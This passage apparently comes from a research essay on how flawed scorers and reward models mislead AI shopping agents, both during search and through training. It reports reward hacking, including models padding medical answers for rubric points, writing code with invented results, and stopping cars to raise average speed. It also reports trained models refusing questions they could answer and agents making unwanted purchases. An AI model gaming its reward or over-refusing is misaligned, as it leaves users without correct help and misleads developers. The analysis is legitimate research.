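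The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent and that every task is equally hard, which isn't true of real shopping attempts. Visa (2026) gave 22 AI models 15 shopping scenarios and let each model try each scenario three times. The models passed 57.2% of the runs. If every run had the same independent chance of passing, a model would pass all three runs of a scenario 19% of the time, but the actual rate was 34.2%. Some combinations of model and scenario must be much easier than others.

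More search helps only on tasks where the agent can find a full match. Suppose the average chance of a full match is still 0.1 per attempt, but it is 0.2 on half of the tasks and zero on the other half, perhaps because the store doesn't stock the item. If each kind of partial match still has a probability of 0.3, an agent with a colour-first scorer buys the wrong size in 50% of cases after 30 attempts, compared with 4% when the chance is 0.1 on every task.

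Chen and colleagues' results show a similar limit. On one set of household tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 74% of single attempts. If five attempts were independent, at least one would succeed 99.9% of the time, but when the reward model chose among five attempts, its choice succeeded only 84% of the time. Either the attempts tended to fail on the same tasks, or the reward model passed over successful attempts, or both, and the published results don't show which.

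### When more attempts make the choice worse

A factual gap can do more damage, because the scorer may rank a wrong answer above the right one. Suppose half of an agent's attempts choose the dragonfly, which is correct, and half choose the chipmunk, but the attempts are otherwise alike. A scorer that always prefers the chipmunk will select the dragonfly only if all N attempts chose it. The probability of that is 0.5^N, which is 50% for one attempt, 6% for four and 0.1% for ten, so making more attempts lowers the chance of selecting the right answer.

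The scorer can also override an agent that usually chooses correctly. If the agent picks the dragonfly, the right answer, in 90% of single attempts, best-of-ten sampling with this scorer lowers its accuracy to 35%.

These results assume that the scorer consistently ranks the two animals in the wrong order. The scorer would do less harm if the choice of animal had no effect on the score and irrelevant details decided the ranking. The first agent would then be right half the time for any N, and the extra attempts would only waste computation.

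A scorer might always rate the same answer higher for a given pair of animals, but be right about only half of the pairs. An agent that guesses would then average exactly 50% however many attempts it makes. As it makes more attempts, though, it becomes almost certain to be right on half of the pairs and wrong on the rest. The average hides this difference, so a developer would have to look at the results for each pair to notice it.

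### Changing the weights on purpose

One experiment in *ARMAP* comes close to testing how different weights affect an agent's choices. Chen and colleagues subtracted the product's price from the reward model's score, so that cheaper purchases ranked higher, and left the agent and the reward model unchanged. The average price paid by the large Llama agent fell from $102.20 to $65.50 with best-of-N and from $97.90 to $69.00 with tree search.

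They present this as an advantage, since a user can steer the agent without retraining it. But the agent would follow an accidental change in the weights just as readily. The average matching reward under best-of-N fell only from 62.0 to 57.5, even though the agent spent 36% less. A benchmark average can therefore change little even when the agent's purchases change considerably.

### Stopping at the first good score

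An agent that retries until its score passes a threshold can stop too early if the reward model scores a partial match too high. ARMAP's retrying agents had up to ten trials. Chen and colleagues do not report the thresholds, but the invented probabilities for the shade show how much the choice of threshold matters. The calculation again treats the trials as independent, although a Reflexion agent writes notes after each failure to improve its next trial.

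If only a full match passes the threshold, the agent finds one within ten trials 65% of the time, the same as with best-of-ten. When it doesn't, it follows the WebShop rule and submits the last trial whatever its score. Overall, the agent ends up with a white shade in the wrong size 12% of the time, compared with 34% for best-of-ten. Misweighting does no harm in this case because the agent never uses the scores to choose between partial matches.

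If the threshold is instead low enough for any white shade to pass, the agent stops at the first one it finds, after two or three trials on average. That shade is the wrong size 75% of the time and a full match the other 25%, and allowing more trials would make almost no difference. With a scorer that put size first, the agent could stop just as early, but it would at least end up with a shade that fits.

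Choosing one careful threshold doesn't solve the problem, since the same number may be strict for a window shade and lenient for toothpaste.

In the dragonfly example, the worst case is a threshold between the two animals' scores. The agent then rejects every correct attempt and keeps trying until it picks the chipmunk. If half of its attempts are right, it has a 99.9% chance of picking the chipmunk within ten trials. After each correct attempt, it would also write a note about what went wrong, which could mislead it on the next one. If both animals score above the threshold, the agent keeps its first trial. It also keeps its first trial if neither does, because that was the rule for ScienceWorld. In both cases, it is right half the time.

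This rule may also explain why retrying barely helped the weakest agent. On the ScienceWorld variants seen in training, the Phi agent scored 9.6 with retrying and 9.5 when it always took the most likely action. If few trials passed the threshold, the agent would mostly have submitted its first trial, and that alone would have kept the score from changing much. Chen and colleagues suspect instead that weak agents are poor at learning from their own notes.

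### Searching in the wrong place

In best-of-N, a wrong score can only affect the choice among attempts the agent has already made. In tree search, it also affects which attempts the agent makes next.

ARMAP's tree search favours actions that have led to a high score, as well as those with few visits. For each action, it records the highest score of any trajectory that followed, not the average, so one inflated score can make the search keep favouring an action even if every later trajectory from it scores badly.

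Suppose the agent has tried two window shades. Shade A is available in the right size and colour, but the agent selected only the size on its first attempt. Shade B comes in the right colour but not the right size. A colour-first scorer rates the attempt with shade B higher, so the search tends to return to shade B. The agent has eight of its ten trajectories left, and each further attempt with shade A has, say, a 20% chance of getting both options right. If all eight go to shade A, the agent has an 83% chance of finding the full match. That chance falls to 59% if only four do, and to 20% if only one does. The search's preference for actions with few visits limits the damage by eventually sending the agent back to shade A.

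ARMAP's search could explore only ten paths, so it could spend few of them on such detours. The agents considered up to ten actions at each state, and a purchase took four or five actions on average. Ten choices at each of four steps would make 10,000 possible paths.

The ability to go back is valuable when the scores are good. In one WebShop example, the first search did not return the right product, so the agent with tree search went back, searched again and found it. The agents without tree search did not go back. Tree search helps here only if the reward model gives the first results a low score.

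Tree search had the best average result in *ARMAP*, but it did not always beat best-of-N with the same reward model. On ScienceWorld, the Llama 8B agent scored 32.5 with tree search and 35.7 with best-of-N on the variants seen in training, and 24.9 and 28.1 on the unseen ones. Wrong scores that led the search into poor branches could explain this, but so could chance or the small budget.

### Wrong purchases on real websites

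An agent that picks the wrong shade in a simulated store does no real harm. In *A Functionality-Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Web Agents in E-commerce Domains*, Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on the live Amazon website with 400 requests. Their benchmark, Amazon-Bench, separates benign failures, which leave the user no worse off, from harmful ones, such as ordering the wrong item or saving an incorrect address.

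Depending on the agent, 4–9% of attempts ended in a harmful failure. The rate was 13–23% for requests to act on a product, such as buying it or adding it to the cart, and 2–9% for product searches. Even GPT-4.1, the most successful model overall, failed on 36% of requests to act on a product, and more than two fifths of those failures were harmful.

A GPT-4o judge labelled the outcomes and agreed with human graders on 92.5% of the 120 attempts they checked. Its error rate is about as large as the overall rate of harmful failures, so the overall figures are rough. Grading errors are less likely to explain the higher rate for product requests. The models are also old, from 2025 or earlier.

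An agent can fail harmfully without making a bad choice between products. In one case, a user asked for one Coach shoulder bag. The agent, based on Claude 3.7, added the bag to the cart from the search results, did not detect that this had worked, and added it again from the product page. Zhang and colleagues do not attribute this or any other failure to a reward model.

Newer models still buy the wrong things. In a test by Visa, which sells payment services for AI shopping, 54% of the failed runs, or about 23% of all runs, ended in a purchase. As Roberts (2026) explains in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops*, the customer was an AI agent that volunteered only some of its requirements. A run also failed if the model had not discovered all of them, so some of the products bought in failed runs may have suited the customer.

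When nothing suitable was available in this test, the correct choice was to buy nothing. Best-of-N is badly suited to this because it keeps the highest-scoring attempt even if all of them are poor. The agent would buy nothing only if one of its attempts ended without a purchase and the scorer ranked that attempt first.

When customers only imply some of their requirements, full matches are rarer, so misweighting can affect the result more often. In *EComAgentBench* (2026), the average accuracy of seven models fell from 51.8% on shopping requests with at most one implied requirement to 27.2% on those with three or more. Adding explicit requirements did not have this effect. If attempts were independent, this drop in accuracy would raise the chance that four attempts were all wrong from 5% to 28%.

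Companies already offer agents that shop for consumers. Meta's Muse can browse, choose a product and check out, according to Sataua (2026) in *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out*. OpenAI made its Dots agents available to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on December 2, 2026. US Plus and Pro subscribers can approve the agents' purchases through a digital wallet, according to Keverenge (2026) in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*. Roberts notes that it is still unclear who is liable when an agent buys something the user didn't want.

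A user's approval can prevent a wrong purchase only if the user notices the mistake. *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy* (Landymore, 2026) describes an investor, Matt Smith, who received 72 eggs that were not on his shopping list. His agent had put four cartons of 18 in the cart, and according to the agent, Smith had checked out himself. The agent first suggested that it had misread a photo of the list, but could give no other reason when Smith pointed out that the list didn't mention eggs. Nothing in the account suggests that a reward model was involved.

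## What a model trained on a scorer takes from it

When an agent uses a scorer only to choose among its attempts, a developer can fix the scorer's errors by replacing it. Reinforcement learning changes the agent's own weights, so the effects of a scoring error can remain after the scorer is replaced. How much harm the error does then depends on whether the agent applies it to tasks it never saw in training.

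The most detailed evidence comes from question answering. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained language models in 814 runs to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". They checked which of the graders' errors and how much of their knowledge appeared in the models' answers to new questions.

### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

The trained models were Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each run used 750 training questions and about 750 different test questions. An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if it was rejected, while "I don't know" always scored 0.5. With an accurate grader, answering therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know" only if the model is right more than half the time.

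For each question, the model gave eight responses, and training made the ones with above-average rewards more likely. An accepted answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.5, and a rejected answer earns 0. Suppose six responses name the right capital and two are "I don't know". If the grader accepts the capital, the average reward is 0.875, so naming it is 0.125 above average. If the grader wrongly rejects it, the average is 0.125 and "I don't know" is 0.375 above average, so the model learns to refuse a question it can answer.

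The graders included an answer key, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a judge that was shown the reference answer, and five LLM judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters that were not shown it. Each of these five estimated the probability that an answer was correct and accepted the answer if that probability was above a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the judge based on Qwen3.5 accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained with it learned to answer nearly every question.

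Yue and Vance therefore made the judges stricter by raising the thresholds until each judge accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers, or as many as the answer key did. At the strictest setting, the Qwen judge's threshold was a probability of about 0.98, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, an answer it had given 0.96. On one question set, the judge could answer 67–81% of the questions on which it had rejected a right answer, so most of these rejections were not due to missing facts.

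### Errors about single answers rarely spread

A model trained on a lenient judge memorises the wrong answers that the judge rewards. On training questions, a judge accepted wrong answers from the model trained on it 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions, the difference was 3 points.

This was clearer with an artificial grader that accepted a fixed, arbitrary 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a formula that no model could guess. When models trained with this grader gave wrong answers, it accepted 83–85% of them on training questions but only 35–36% on new questions, which is the rate expected by chance.

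The trained models picked up little of a grader's correct knowledge either. Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers per question from the untrained model and had it abstain on the questions where the samples agreed least, as often as the trained model abstained. On a scale where a fully correct model scores 100 and one that always abstains scores 50, models trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points lower than this baseline, those trained with Sonnet scored 0.3 higher, and those trained with the judge that saw the reference scored 1.0 higher.

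Training corrected some answers, but it also made some right answers wrong, even when the grader had no knowledge to pass on. After subtracting that effect, the knowledge of the three better-informed graders added 0.4 to 1.2 points, or about one corrected answer per hundred questions. A reward can only favour answers that the model already gives, and the model answers new questions without the grader.

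A scorer that wrongly ranks a dragonfly below a chipmunk might do little harm beyond that pair. But ScienceWorld draws its animals from a fixed list, so an agent trained there could meet the same pair again and repeat the memorised mistake.

### Errors about a kind of question do spread

The results were very different when a judge rejected right answers to many questions of the same kind. Llama's training set had 17 questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic, and the untrained model answered 12 correctly. At its strictest setting, the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those 12 answers.

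Yue and Vance then tested the trained models on 270 former states and 65 present-day ones that were not in the training data. Before training, Llama could correctly name the capitals of 187 of the former states. Afterwards it refused to give 98% of them, though it still answered almost every question about a present-day state. When trained with three other judges at the same setting, it refused 89–94%.

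Strictness alone explains part of this loss. Yue and Vance also used the answer key but rejected right answers at random, so that the models abstained about as often. Llama then refused to answer 50% of the questions about former-state capitals, and Qwen refused 19%.

To isolate the effect of the twelve answers, they built a grader that copied another strict judge's rejections and changed only the verdicts on those twelve. The table shows how many capitals of former states each model knew before training but refused to give afterward.

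| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The researchers repeated the experiment on Llama with a more lenient grader, which copied the Qwen judge at the setting where the judge accepted as many answers as the answer key did. Llama refused 5% of the questions about capitals when the grader accepted all twelve answers and 90% when it rejected them all. There were only three runs per condition, but the lowest refusal rate with the answers rejected (79%) was far above the highest with them accepted (13%).

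The trained models also turned the judges' moderate differences into nearly all-or-nothing behavior. The strict judge based on OLMo rejected 84% of Llama's right answers about former states and 46% of those about present-day ones. The Llama models trained with that judge refused 89% of questions about former states and 5% of those about present-day ones.

The models could still name most of these capitals. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" to force an answer, Llama correctly named about 95% of the former-state capitals it had refused to give, and Qwen about 90%. A developer who finds such a loss may therefore only need to correct the model's tendency to refuse.

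The refusals extended beyond capitals. On new questions of the form "In what country is X?", Llama models trained by the strict judges refused to answer 83% of the questions that the untrained model had almost always answered correctly. Models trained with random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

These effects were weaker in three smaller models. All the main runs included a penalty that kept the trained model close to the original. Without it, two Llama runs with a lenient judge lost about half their accuracy, so the finding that knowledge survives training may not hold for other training methods.

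### Why the usual measurements miss the loss

In the regular test set for these runs, Llama had answered correctly only 11 questions about capitals of former states, out of 750 questions in total. Refusing all 11 would lower accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and the average reward by 0.7 points.

In the experiment with the lenient grader, the models stopped answering almost a whole category of questions when the grader rejected the twelve answers, but they abstained on 6% of test questions overall, compared with 8% when it accepted them. The average reward fell by 2.6 points, but a developer would need a comparison run to notice, and the reward doesn't show which questions the models stopped answering.

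Strict judges mostly changed which questions the models refused rather than how many. Out of every 100 new questions, models trained with strict judges refused to answer 25.5 whose answers they knew, compared with 26.6 for models that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often.

Yue and Vance recommend checking the judge before training by counting how often it rejects the untrained model's most consistent answers to each kind of question. The categories need to be narrow. Of the ten kinds of question they compared for Llama, questions about capitals had the lowest rejection rate (18%) because most were about familiar countries, so a developer who counted all capitals together would have missed the problem with former states.

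### Why a vote among judges did not help

Yue and Vance also trained models on the majority verdict of five judges, which would remove most mistakes if the judges' mistakes were unrelated. The vote again accepted 35% of answers. It distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than any single judge did, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers. The trained Llama models refused 95% of the former-state capitals, and the Qwen models refused 85%. A looser vote rejected only two to four of the twelve, but Yue and Vance did not train models on it.

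Other studies have found that LLM judges share many errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measures this with a standard formula for the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as k correlated ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a ρ of 0.39 for its nine judges, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

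*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a correlation of 0.21 between judges on a panel of ten, which made the panel equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. By the formula, adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.21, or about 4.8.

Using better judges from different companies may not solve this. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise finds that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

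Yue and Vance had more success without a judge. They accepted an answer only if at least 20 of the untrained model's 32 samples agreed on it, and otherwise rewarded only "I don't know". Models trained this way scored, on average, within 0.2 points of those trained with the answer key, and refused only 9–11% of the former-state capitals. This method can teach a model when to abstain, but it cannot correct a mistake the model makes consistently. On one question set where Qwen was often confidently wrong, training this way produced a score 3.4 points lower than training with the answer key.

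### Would an agent learn the wrong weights?

Applying the results of Yue and Vance to misweighting is an inference, because they did not train shopping agents and their graders judged whether an answer was right, not which of two imperfect purchases was better.

The main reason to expect misweighting to spread is that a model can recognise when it applies. In experiments, errors spread if they depended on something visible in the question or the answer. For example, models trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A shopping agent can see when an instruction names a colour, so it could learn to prioritise colour even for products it never bought in training.

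A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a scorer adds 5 points for the right colour and 3 for the right size. As in the earlier invented example, 10% of the agent's attempts match in both, 30% only in colour, 30% only in size and 30% in neither. The average score is then

$$0.1 \times 8 + 0.3 \times 5 + 0.3 \times 3 = 3.2$$

A purchase with only the right colour scores above this average, so training makes it more likely, while one with only the right size scores slightly below it and becomes less likely. If the weights were swapped, training would have the opposite effect.

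If the agent learns to find full matches half the time, and the other three outcomes are equally likely, the average score rises to 5.3 and training discourages both kinds of partial match. But if the store stocks no full match, the right colour in the wrong size always scores highest, so training keeps reinforcing that choice.

The effect of a grader's error also depends on whether the model can change its behaviour in response. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders. When a grader rejected right answers written in a certain format, the models stopped using that format and then learned normally. When a grader accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code with made-up results, and their accuracy fell almost to zero. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies,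 Gupta and Joshi (2026) similarly concluded that the pattern of a grader's errors matters more than their frequency.

This probably explains why wrong rejections were so harmful for the capitals. A model can change the format of its answer but not the question, and "I don't know" was the only other response that earned a reward. Misweighting is closer to the "python" case, because an agent can earn the extra points by choosing the right colour. But the damage should be smaller, because the customer asked for that colour.

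Training on written criteria provides more direct evidence. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models with rewards that used the same criteria but weighted them differently. One reward weighted all criteria equally, and another weighted them by how important a language model judged them to be. The table shows how often an automatic judge preferred each model's answers to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

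| Trained model | Before training | Equal weights | Importance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

The weights alone therefore affected how good the trained models were. The experiment does not show whether a model learns a particular wrong priority, such as putting colour above size.

Weighting a reward's criteria better is not always enough. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained to give medical advice with a reward that added up points for separate criteria. The model learned to collect easy points. Its score on the benchmark's detailed criteria rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on physician-written criteria about making the right decision fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", it wrote almost 11,000 characters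 and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

In another version, the researchers tripled the weight of the critical criteria and removed the points for formatting and duplicates, but the score on the physicians' criteria was still only 25.3. The critical criteria were 13.5% of the total, so if all criteria had started with equal weight, the critical ones would have carried only about 38% of the available points after tripling. The researchers also tried grouping the original criteria and giving the model points only for meeting a whole group, and this raised the score to 34.9.

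For a shopping agent, the equivalent would be to choose an item in the wrong size that earns points for its colour, price and several minor features. A scorer could reward this choice even if it gave size more weight than any other single condition.

### Earlier agents trained on wrong weights

Researchers studied misweighted rewards before language-model agents were common. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained small neural networks in four simulated environments. They wrote a "true" reward for each environment but trained the agents on a flawed version of it. They measured how the true reward changed as they made the agents more capable, mainly by using larger networks.

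Of the nine flawed rewards tested, four gave goals the wrong weights. The others left out, replaced or added a goal, or measured one in too small an area.

| Environment | Flaw in the training reward | Wrong weights? | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Yes | No |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed used instead of commute time | No | Yes |
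| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | No | Yes |
| Pandemic policy | Health costs penalised too little | Yes | No |
| Pandemic policy | Political cost left out | No | Yes |
| Atari game | Smooth movement given too little weight | Yes | No |
| Atari game | Penalty for shooting added | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk used instead of treatment cost | No | Yes |

Only one of the four misweighted rewards, the one for lane changes, lowered the true reward, and the drop came suddenly once the network passed a certain size. Four of the other five rewards also lowered it. The Atari result depended on how Pan and colleagues measured capability. Larger networks did not lower the true reward in Atari, but longer training on the misweighted reward first raised it and then lowered it. A developer who tests only a small agent, or stops training early, could miss the drop.

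In the paper's best-known example, the reward replaced the intended goal with the average speed of all cars. Larger networks stopped their own cars on the on-ramp so that highway traffic would not have to slow down. This raised the average speed but gave the passengers in the stopped cars much longer commutes.

The comparison between kinds of flaw is weak because it covers only nine rewards, and the result for each reward depends on how far the researchers distorted it. Still, the comparison suggests that a scorer that ignores a condition, as with the toothpaste, may be more dangerous to train on than one that gives the condition somewhat too little weight.

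Later work reuses the environments but doesn't repeat the tests of wrong weights. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) both use a pandemic reward that omits political cost and an insulin reward that puts money ahead of health, the reverse of the original insulin example. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the flawed traffic reward replaces commute time with speed and the flawed pandemic reward omits political cost, but both give the goals they share with the true rewards the same weights.

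## Teaching a scorer which attribute matters more

A developer who finds that a scorer ranks colour above size can add training pairs that show the right order, specify the weights explicitly, get them from a general language model, or ask the user. The evidence for each approach comes from tasks other than the window-shade task.

### Pairs that compare partial matches

Chen and colleagues suggest training on instructions with more complex and detailed conditions. This could help with overlooked conditions, such as "fluoride free", but it would teach the scorer whether colour or size matters more only if some training pairs compared two partial matches.

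The earlier two-condition example shows what such pairs would do. There, 70% of the failed purchases had the wrong colour, and training gave colour more weight. Now replace one pair in ten with a comparison that a black shade in the right size wins against a white shade in the wrong size. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -0.63 \log \sigma(w_c) - 0.27 \log \sigma(w_s) - 0.10 \log \sigma(w_s - w_c)$$

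where w_c is the weight of colour and w_s the weight of size. Starting from zero, the weights develop as follows.

| Training so far (t) | Colour weight | Size weight | Probability of preferring the right size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 7.7 | 13.9 | over 0.99 |

The colour weight, w_c, is larger at first because colour errors are still the most common, but the size weight, w_s, overtakes it at about t = 10. The pairs that the scorer ranks correctly by the smallest gap change the weights most, so training evens out the two smallest gaps, w_c and w_s − w_c. These are equal when w_s is twice w_c, so the ratio of w_s to w_c tends to 2 to 1.

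Any share of these pairs eventually reverses the order, but a small share may take too long. With one pair in a hundred instead of one in ten, the reversal takes more than ten times as much training. ARMAP's shopping model was trained for only three passes over its data, so a few new pairs might have changed little.

The 2 to 1 ratio also doesn't measure how much worse a shade is when it doesn't fit. Suppose the instruction has several minor conditions, and the new pairs set size against only one of them at a time. Training then tends to give size a weight of 2 and each minor condition a weight of 1. A shade in the wrong size that meets two minor conditions scores about the same as one that meets only the size, and a shade in the wrong size that meets three scores higher. If buyers would still rather have the shade that fits, the training data must also include pairs that set size against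 several minor conditions at once.

Disagreement between raters helps set the weights, though one ranking still can't suit both groups of buyers. If 60% prefer the shade that fits and 40% the white one, the difference between the weights settles at ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, which reproduces the 60% exactly. In the long run, the share of colour errors in the other pairs no longer matters.

ARMAP's method could generate such pairs by altering one successful trajectory in two ways, once to get the colour wrong and once to get the size wrong. It could not label which purchase is better, because both score the same under WebShop's matching reward. That label has to come from a person, a written rule or another model.

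### Letting the first difference decide

The easiest way to label many pairs is to apply a written rule. Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) used one in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* to train models that score answers to legal questions. They started from 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and gave each question six sets of retrieved passages. Only three of the six sets contained the passage that answers the question. Four language models then answered every question with each of its sets, which produced 2,400 answers.

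A language model labelled each answer on four points, and the rule compares two answers to the same question in this order:

1. Did the model attempt an answer or decline?
2. Do the passages support the answer?
3. Is the answer correct?
4. Is it complete?

The first point on which the two answers differ decides which one wins, and the points below it don't count. If the passages don't contain the answer to the question, only the first point counts, and a response that declines to answer wins. The researchers dropped ties, which left 1,220 pairs out of 3,600 comparisons.

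For window shades, the order might be size, then price, then colour, then ease of installation. If a developer wants this order to hold for every combination of conditions, each weight must exceed the sum of all the weights below it, so that minor conditions can't add up to outweigh a more important one. The smallest whole numbers that work are 8, 4, 2 and 1. A shade that meets only the size condition then scores 8 and beats one that meets the other three, which scores 7.

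The legal data also show how such a rule can fail in practice. The question of whether to answer at all decided 957 of the 1,220 pairs, while completeness decided only 38, so a scorer trained on these pairs gets many examples decided by the top of the list and very few decided by the bottom. A pair also teaches the order of two points only if they favor different answers, as when the better-supported answer is less complete.

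Length was a bigger problem because refusals averaged about 11 tokens and the answers they were paired with about 100, so a scorer could rank many pairs correctly by length. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the legal pairs raised its accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. When Franzone and colleagues rewrote refusals and rejected answers to make their lengths similar, accuracy rose to 81.8%. The test pairs had the same kind of rewriting, so some of that gain may come from familiarity with the style. A developer who adds pairs of window shades should similarly check that the shade that fits isn't usually the cheaper one or the one with the shorter trajectory.

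The labels were fairly stable. When three other language models repeated the labelling, 91.7% of the pairs kept their direction and 1.2% reversed. That stability does not mean the order is right, and Franzone and colleagues describe theirs as one option among several. A strict order is also too crude for shopping. It would rank a black shade of exactly 66 inches above a white one of 65.5 inches, even though many buyers would happily accept the white one.

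### Checklists and stated weights

Another approach is to write down how much each attribute matters, because nobody can read this from inside the network. The simplest version is a checklist. *Web-Shepherd* (Kim, Chae and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to turn an instruction into a list of subgoals and then judge each action of a web agent against the list. Each item's score is the model's confidence that the item is done plus half its confidence that the item is in progress. The action's score is the average over all items.

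They tested the scorer on 165 web tasks. At each step, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini proposed five actions and took the one with the highest score. Without a scorer, the agent completed 23.6% of the tasks. When GPT-4o-mini also scored the actions, the agent completed 15.8% without a checklist and 24.2% with one. With the trained 8-billion-parameter scorer, it completed 34.5%.

A checklist makes it harder to overlook a condition, so it can help with the toothpaste error. It doesn't help with misweighting, because averaging the items gives each one the same weight, just as the matching reward does. Kim and colleagues also found that some checklists contained invented items, such as using a filter that the website didn't have. A checklist is also useful only if it affects the score. A version of their scorer trained on the same data with the Bradley-Terry loss made poor use of the checklist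 and did worse.

Stated importance is the obvious next step. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question and label each one by importance. An essential criterion was worth 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. Avoiding a listed pitfall was worth 0.9. The reward is the share of the available points that an answer earns:

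$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and w_j is the criterion's weight.

For the shade, size is essential (1.0), colour is important (0.7) and easy installation is optional (0.3), so the right size counts for more than the right colour. But weights that look sensible individually can still give the wrong answer when added together. A white, easily installed shade in the wrong size scores 0.7 + 0.3 = 1.0, the same as a shade that fits but has neither of the other attributes.

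Importance labels made little difference in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and scored it against criteria written by physicians. The model scored 37.2% with the labels and 38.8% without them. Using only the essential criteria gave 34.9%, so the breadth of the list mattered more than the weights. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, by contrast, importance weights clearly beat equal weights for three chat models. The two studies differ in their tasks, criteria and weighting methods, so stated importance can help, but developers can't rely on it.

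Gunjal and colleagues got their best overall results by giving a judge the whole labelled list and asking for one score from 1 to 10. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but potentially brittle. A single overall score avoids the arithmetic problem above but hides the weights again.

A veto is a more targeted repair. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), an answer earns partial credit weighted by importance, but a confirmed pitfall cancels that credit. If "does not fit the window" were a pitfall, a shade that didn't fit couldn't make up for it by meeting minor conditions. This works best when the size is easy to check. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) separates criteria that a program can verify from those that need a language model's judgment, and "66 inches wide" is the first kind. A veto can't rank two shades that both fail to fit, but the agent probably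 shouldn't buy either.

All these weights are fixed in advance for a question. ArmoRM, a reward model from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), learns to set them itself. It first gives an answer 19 separate scores for general qualities such as helpfulness. A second, small network reads only the prompt and produces 19 weights that sum to one:

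$$r(x, y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, s_k(x, y)$$

Here s_k is the score for quality k, and g_k is its weight for prompt x. The published model also corrects for bias before it outputs the final score.

A shopping version with scores for size, colour and price could give size a high weight for a window shade and a lower one for a scarf. A developer could also print the weights and notice a bad one before any agent used it. The weights vary so much with the prompt that *reward-lens*, a software library for inspecting reward models, warns against summarising them as a single direction in the network. The small network still has to learn its weights from preference data. If the pairs in that data never require a choice between size and colour, being able to read the weights doesn't make them any more likely to be right.

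### Adjusting the score by hand

A developer can also add a term to the reward model's score without changing the model itself. Chen and colleagues subtracted the price to steer their agent towards cheaper products. Under tree search, this lowered the matching reward by 4.4 points. Subtracting the number of actions instead lowered it by only 1.3 points and shortened the average trajectory from 4.5 actions to 4.0.

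The same method could fix the shade example. In the original two-condition version, colour's weight was only 0.85 higher than size's, so adding one point whenever the size is right would make size count for more than colour. This bonus requires no training, and the developer can remove it at any time.

The amount is hard to choose because a reward model's scores have no fixed unit. Suppose a developer subtracts 0.05 points per dollar. In the original example, the colour weight was 1.82 early in training, so the right colour would be worth about $36 to the agent. Late in training the weight was 8.85, so the right colour would be worth $177, even though the data and preferences were the same. The developer therefore has to set the amount again whenever the reward model changes. A bonus for size also needs a reliable check of whether the size is right, and the bonus would be wrong for products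 where size hardly matters.

### Training a judge to find the differences that matter

The scorers described so far either apply a list written before anyone has seen the attempts or produce a number without explanation. *RightDiff* instead trains a judge to first list the differences between two answers and mark each as material or immaterial. Differences in factual accuracy, reasoning or how well the answers meet the user's explicit requirements are material, while differences in length and formatting are immaterial unless the user made a request about them. The judge then turns the material differences into criteria, compares the answers on each criterion and gives a verdict.

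A large language model created the training examples by carrying out these steps separately. When it wrote the criteria, it had the instruction and the list of differences but not the full answers. This made it harder to choose an answer first and then invent criteria to justify the choice.

The judge then went through reinforcement learning, where its reward was the product of two numbers:

$$R = R_{\text{verdict}} \times R_{\text{evidence}}$$

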